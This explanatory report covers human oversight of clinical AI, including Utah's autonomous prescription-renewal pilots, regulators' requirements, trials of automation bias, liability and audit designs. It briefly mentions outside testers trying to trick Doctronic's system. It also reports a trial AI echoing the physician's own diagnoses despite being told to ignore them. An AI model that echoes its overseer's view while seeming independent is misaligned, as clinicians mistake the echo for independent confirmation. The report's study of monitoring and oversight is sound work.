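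The 97% is too high because the second physician saw only the cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could only raise the score. If second physicians had also checked the approved renewals, they would presumably have questioned some of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for a better measure: how often physicians disagree with the AI compared with how often they disagree with each other.

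Although the AI is described as autonomous, it passed the other 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save patients time, but it would send fewer doubtful cases to physicians, who are best placed to resolve them.

A high rate of agreement also can't show that the renewals were right. The physicians judged them using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention that a hospital had stopped the drug, the AI and the physician would both approve the renewal, and their agreement would count as a success.

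The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state had heard of no serious safety incidents by spring. Doctronic itself analysed the cases where physicians and its AI disagreed, and rated the risk minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. In August, seven months into the agreement, physicians were still approving every prescription renewal.

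#### The autumn expansion

In October 2026 Utah announced three more AI pilots, which could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the most novel one, in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The other two pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun as of early October.

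Nolla's task is closer to eye screening than to general practice. The app analyzes photographs of the face, chooses from a fixed list of treatments, and can prescribe only creams and other drugs applied to the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. A disagreement rate below 4% may not matter much for a mild skin cream, but it would be alarming for blood thinners.

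Legion, another company in the programme, uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Before physicians can reduce their oversight, the Utah Department of Commerce requires them to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate is well below both targets, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

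Meeting these targets wouldn't rule out rare but serious harm. Suppose an AI's decisions seriously injure one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing no such injury is 78% among the first 250 patients and 29% among the first 1,250. It is 55% for Nolla's first 600 patients. Getting through the early stages of a pilot without an injury is therefore reassuring about common dangers but only weak evidence against rare ones. Utah could detect rarer harms by continuing to follow patients after physicians stop reviewing each case.

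The state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), who will need a group to compare the AI's patients with. People who choose to renew their drugs through a chatbot may be younger or healthier than those who see a doctor, and the state concedes in its own memorandum that nobody knows how the two groups differ. If Utah offered the service to a randomly chosen half of the patients who wanted it, the evaluators could compare how many in each half took their drugs, had a dangerous reaction or ended up in hospital.

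## How should oversight of clinical AI be designed?

Utah's plan to stop reviewing each AI prescription is unusual, because a clinician is normally supposed to check an AI's output before it affects a patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) think patients can't rely on this check, although they report in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend it.

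### What regulators ask of the reviewer

The FDA regulates much clinical software as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs are exempt, using four conditions that Congress set in 2016. An exempt program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

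The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by explaining in plain language what data the software uses and how it performed in tests. The software should also flag missing or suspect patient information for the clinician. This condition covers how developers design and label the product, not whether busy clinicians do the review.

The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. However, a clinician with thirty patients to see may have just as little time to check a routine recommendation.

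The FDA regulates scan-reading software as a medical device. It can decide that such a product is safe enough to work without a clinician, as it did with the eye-screening software IDx-DR.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, explains that hospitals must appoint qualified people to supervise each system. These supervisors must be able to recognise unreliable outputs and have the authority and technical means to change the system or switch it off. A hospital could meet these requirements without having someone approve every output.

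Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to medical devices yet. Amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk rules for these devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July 2026.

The WHO's recommendation isn't binding. American doctors have more reason to worry about an April 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license them. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the federation's view that a physician who uses AI "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The federation accepted that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its answer, but still expected them to justify how they used it.

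### The case against relying on review

Critics object that people are bad at this kind of checking. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to guarantee the safety of AI, and suggests ways to design systems that support clinicians' vigilance. Wachter also opposes removing doctors from these decisions, so a person can doubt doctors' vigilance without supporting autonomous AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, think that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. The experiments on automation bias described earlier support much of this criticism, although they included far more AI errors than most clinicians would see.

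Review can also shift responsibility from developers to clinicians. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees what she thinks is a harmless cyst while performing a thyroid ultrasound. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

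Few people will blame a doctor for an unnecessary biopsy that the software recommended, but a single missed cancer could end in a lawsuit. She therefore has a reason to accept flags that she believes are wrong. Training her to recognise AI errors wouldn't remove this incentive.

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar argument. Usually, the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician is left to do a "sense check", but she is still legally responsible for the decision.

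In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also objected to indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays if a patient sues. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that some doctors want more protection than the AMA proposed.

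Doctors have an obvious interest in the outcome, and shielding them completely from liability would weaken their reason to check the AI's recommendations. It would be better to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. A developer that hid a known fault should be held responsible, and so should a hospital that allowed ten seconds for each review. A doctor who prescribed penicillin after the patient mentioned an allergy to it would be at fault whatever the AI recommended.

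### Why someone still has to answer

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend keeping a clinician in charge of treatment decisions for reasons other than accuracy. In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. They also write that good care often departs from the guideline, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

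They think a clinician who will be held accountable weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. This is plausible, but accountability can also make doctors defensive, as in the thyroid example, where the endocrinologist may order the biopsy to protect herself.

Parsons and Rodman also say a clinician's "ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision", a condition that many current arrangements don't meet. A doctor who approves fifty outputs between appointments carries the blame without doing the reasoning, so by their standard her signature isn't enough.

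Being answerable for a patient's treatment is also different from being answerable for the software. The endocrinologist can explain to a patient why she advises against a biopsy, but she can't tell from a few cases a week whether the AI got worse after its last update. Someone at the hospital needs to watch for that and have the power to switch the tool off, as the EU will require.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes how Price, who has studied medical AI governance, would separate these jobs. For now, he wants hospitals and regulators to give reviewing clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate some AI systems as independent tools that don't need constant supervision. This would matter especially in poorly funded clinics, where staff have the least time to supervise.

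### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to divide work between clinicians and AI, from AI that only highlights relevant information to AI that makes decisions a clinician can later approve or veto. A simpler design choice is whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 American physicians, who each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system and then decided whether to revise them. The AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with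 the physician's and criticising each one.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. That group also seems to have been slightly faster.

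The 75% comes from the physician-first group's initial answers, not from a separate group. Some of these physicians' improvement may therefore have come from taking a second look, which can help even without AI. But a second look alone would probably have helped them less. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians gained almost nothing from using ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the design of the collaboration. They may be right, but their trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and its participants had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial. Participants also had to paste in the whole case, so even those who were poor at asking questions got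 a full answer.

The trial revealed a problem with asking the AI after the doctor has already made a diagnosis. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had seen them, and in 3% where it hadn't. It leaned towards the doctor's opinion even though it was instructed to ignore that opinion. A doctor might take this agreement as independent confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her own view. Developers could avoid the problem by having the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

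### Answering first when the AI is failing

The AI in that trial was usually right, so the results are little evidence of whether physicians would notice if it stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) deliberately made an AI fail. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants the AI was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

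Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they get help. The researchers expected it to protect participants from the AI's mistakes.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't protect participants from its errors. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong. In that last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The participants who answered first gave up correct answers after the AI contradicted them, but they had not become worse at judging the sounds.

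Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. Participants became less confident in their own initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves when they and the AI disagreed because they had heard that the AI was very accurate.

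A real AI would rarely collapse this fast, and a doctor seeing a patient in person would have more information than a recording provides. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the on-screen picture, so they can't tell how much of the result came from the AI's answers alone. But the study gives hospitals good reason not to assume that an independent first reading will protect patients.

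Doctors' first readings could still be useful to the hospital, which could compare them with the AI's answers across many patients. If doctors classify 75% of heart sounds correctly by themselves, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with the AI more often as its error rate rises.

| AI's accuracy | Share of cases in which doctor and AI disagree |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30% |
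| 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 75% |

If the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, a hospital that pooled 200 cases would see, on average, about 90 disagreements instead of 60. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a rise. A doctor who had seen only ten of those cases would average four or five disagreements instead of three, and would probably not notice the change. Schlicker and colleagues similarly conclude that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions.

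### Directing attention to likely errors

Doctors could also check only the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 5 errors in 100 cases and marks 15 of its answers as uncertain. If 4 of the errors are among those 15, a doctor who checks only the marked answers can catch most of the errors with about a seventh of the work of checking every answer. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 15 marked answers will contain fewer than one error on average, and the marks will mostly give doctors false reassurance about the other 85.

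Confidence signals are among the behavioural nudges that researchers have begun to test on physicians. Sujan and colleagues included one in their hypothetical insulin pump. When the pump calculated a 70% chance that changing the dosing scale was right and a 30% chance that keeping it was, it changed the scale and displayed a marker to alert the nurse. Such a signal could help with hard cases, but it may not help with a malfunction, because software that receives the wrong patient's blood test may still report high confidence in its answer.

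Clinicians using AI Consult in Nairobi did the work themselves, and the software interrupted only when it detected a possible mistake. This design keeps clinicians in practice, and a false alarm causes little disruption if they dismiss it quickly. It has more evidence from real patients than the other designs discussed here, but that evidence doesn't establish that the patients' health improved. Clinicians may also take the absence of an alert as approval.

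Under autonomy with sampled audit, which Utah intends to reach, the AI acts by itself and clinicians check some of its decisions later. An audit can't protect patients whose decisions aren't checked, and it may come too late for the others. Its main purpose is to find faults before they affect more people. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a year and 10 of them are dangerous, there is about a 35% chance that a random audit of 1,000 decisions includes none of the 10.

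Auditors would find more errors by concentrating on risky drugs, unusual patients and decisions the AI was unsure about. But they would also need some randomly chosen cases, because otherwise they would never find the AI's confident mistakes in cases that seem simple. Utah's early results come mostly from the stage when physicians still approved every renewal, so they can't show how well sampling works.

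Whichever design a hospital chooses, it can test its reviewers. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes planting known errors in the cases reviewers see and counting how many they catch. Neely is a governance consultant, and the post argues for the idea but doesn't report a trial of it. Still, the test would directly measure reviewers' ability to catch errors, which regulators take for granted. It might also keep reviewers alert. If a doctor checks 50 outputs a day and the AI is wrong once in 1,000, she meets a real error about every 20 working days, but one planted error a day would give her something to find each day.

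The hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient, for example by revealing each one as soon as the reviewer had responded. It would also need to plant quite a lot of errors. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which is precise enough to judge a department but not to rank its doctors.

### What resilience engineering adds

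These designs mostly treat review as a way to catch the AI's errors. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) suggest asking how people and AI can make decisions safely together, rather than how to put a human in the loop to make the AI's decisions safe. Resilience engineers draw several practical recommendations from this, though few have been tested against patients' outcomes.

Sujan and colleagues recommend studying real work before installing anything, by watching staff, interviewing them and mapping their tasks. They suggest this because a machine that enforces the official procedure may block adjustments that patients depend on and lead staff to invent workarounds. It could also remove conversations through which nurses and doctors learn to trust one another. Their analysis found likely problems with the insulin pump, but they didn't test whether fixing them would reduce harm. Experience with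 computerised prescribing in Pittsburgh and Seattle suggests that such preparation matters, but doesn't prove it.

Reviewers also need the means to do the job. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and practical ability to intervene. Time is the easiest to check. If a proper review takes two minutes, a doctor with 50 outputs a day needs an hour and 40 minutes to review them. If her schedule doesn't include that time, the hospital can expect her to skip most of the checking.

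Nobody has shown that meeting the four conditions reduces harm. The Nairobi clinics provide indirect support, since errors fell much more after managers began coaching the officers and giving them feedback. Training alone may not be enough. Sujan and colleagues cite a driving study in which people learned about the limits of a self-driving car, but within a week were relying on it and spending most of the journey reading or on their phones.

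Staff need someone to refer doubtful cases to and a way to keep working if they switch the AI off. An alarm that only the bedside nurse can hear is little use if the decision needs a doctor. The authority to switch off a tool is little help if the department no longer has enough staff to work without it. Utah's pilots include a way to refer cases to a physician, but nobody has compared ways of handing cases over.

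Health services have started to worry about staff losing skills. Ireland's health regulator published the country's first national guidance on AI in health and social care in July 2026, and it is concerned about overreliance, according to The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026). *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines each AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

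A common suggestion is regular practice without AI. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends setting aside time for it in daily work, along with simulations and case discussions. If the AI is good, turning it off means worse care for some patients. For example, if it helps doctors find adenomas in an extra 5 of every 100 patients, turning it off for 100 out of 1,000 patients means missing adenomas in about 5 more people. Simulations avoid this harm but may not exercise the same skills. Since researchers haven't established how much skill doctors lose, they can't yet say how much practice would be worthwhile. Hospitals also have to decide which skills doctors need to retain, a question Eric Poon of Duke Health raised at a conference reported by Tanner.

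The idea closest to Safety-II is to learn from overrides that went well. Hospitals usually investigate when a clinician wrongly rejects an AI's advice and a patient is harmed, but nobody may ever hear about a correct rejection. The clinician may have noticed something that the developers could add to the software, or that other clinicians should look for. A hospital could ask clinicians to give a short reason for each override and review a sample of the successful ones every month. This would cost a hospital little but is untested, and it would fail if the form took so long that accepting the AI's advice became easier.

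### One thyroid tool, two designs

The endocrinologist's cyst shows how much the design can matter even if the software and the doctor stay the same.

In the first design, the AI's verdict appears on the screen during the scan. The endocrinologist can reject it, but she has to write a justification, and she alone is responsible for the result.

In the second design, she records her own impression before the AI's verdict appears. If the two disagree, the case goes to a second specialist with time set aside for it. This happens even if she changes her mind after seeing the verdict, because participants in the heart-sound study often abandoned correct answers. The second specialist sees both opinions without knowing which came from the AI. The hospital takes responsibility for the process and tracks how often doctors and the AI disagree.

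| What goes wrong | AI's verdict shown during the scan | Doctor records her impression first |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a harmless cyst | The endocrinologist can notice, from the live scan and the patient's history. Rejecting the flag costs her paperwork and legal risk. | She can notice at no personal cost. The second specialist decides from saved images, and the patient may wait a few days. |
| AI misses a cancer | She can notice only if she searches carefully with no prompt. | Her suspicion is on record before she sees the AI's all-clear, so it reaches the second specialist. |
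| Both miss a cancer | Nobody notices until a later scan or symptoms. | The same, unless an audit includes the case. |
| AI gets worse after a scanner upgrade | Each doctor sees a few odd results and may doubt herself. | The hospital sees disagreements rise across all its doctors. |

The second design takes more of the specialists' time. Suppose the clinic examines 1,000 nodules, of which 50 are cancers. The AI flags 90% of the cancers and the endocrinologist flags 80%. Each also flags 10% of the harmless nodules, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 184 nodules. If the second specialist spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them will take about 31 hours.

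Only 13 of those 184 nodules are cancers, and the AI flagged 9 of them, so at most 4 cancers depend on the endocrinologist noticing what the AI missed. The other 171 are harmless nodules that either the AI or the endocrinologist called suspicious, so the main benefit would probably be fewer unnecessary biopsies. A clinic that performs few unnecessary biopsies might reasonably decide that the 31 hours would do more good elsewhere.

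Saved images can also leave the second specialist without information the endocrinologist had, such as the patient's sore throat last week or what she saw as she moved the probe. The clinic could let the endocrinologist add a note about such things, as long as it didn't reveal which opinion was hers.

### What to measure

A hospital can't tell which design works by asking whether a clinician signed off each output. It needs to measure at least five things.

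The hospital should measure harm to patients first. For the thyroid tool, this would include cancers diagnosed late, injuries from biopsies, and operations on nodules that would never have caused trouble. The hospital should compare these with the results of similar clinics that don't have the tool, or introduce it in some clinics before others so that it can compare them.

Oversight should also measure what share of the AI's errors clinicians miss. Reviewing only cases where the clinician and the AI disagreed would leave out every error the clinician accepted, so specialists need to re-read a random sample that includes cases where the two agreed. Planted errors can add to this evidence when real ones are rare.

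False overrides are hard to count because the correct diagnosis is often not known until later. When the endocrinologist rejects a flag, the patient has no biopsy, so nobody immediately learns who was right. If the hospital investigates only the rejected flags that turn out to be cancer, every override it studies will look like a mistake. It could avoid this by arranging a later scan for all patients whose flags were rejected, or for a random sample of them. The hospital can use the AI's error rate and the shares of missed errors and false overrides in the inequality from the discussion of autonomous care to determine whether review prevents more errors than it adds.

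A rescue is a clinician's correction of a problem, including one that began outside the AI. For example, a nurse may notice that a scan belongs to another patient, even though the AI read the scan correctly. The hospital needs to know about such rescues before it removes the nurse from the process.

Finally, the hospital should track how well clinicians perform without AI. Designs in which clinicians read first produce this data automatically, while others need occasional sessions with the tool turned off. The hospital should not use the results for discipline, or clinicians may treat the sessions as exams and try harder than they would during a real outage.

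Each measure can be misleading by itself. Suppose endocrinologists rejected 10% of the AI's flags last year and reject 4% this year. The AI may have improved, or they may have stopped checking. If they still catch 60% of planted errors, the AI has probably improved. If they now catch only 25%, the hospital should look at their workload and what else discourages them from rejecting flags.
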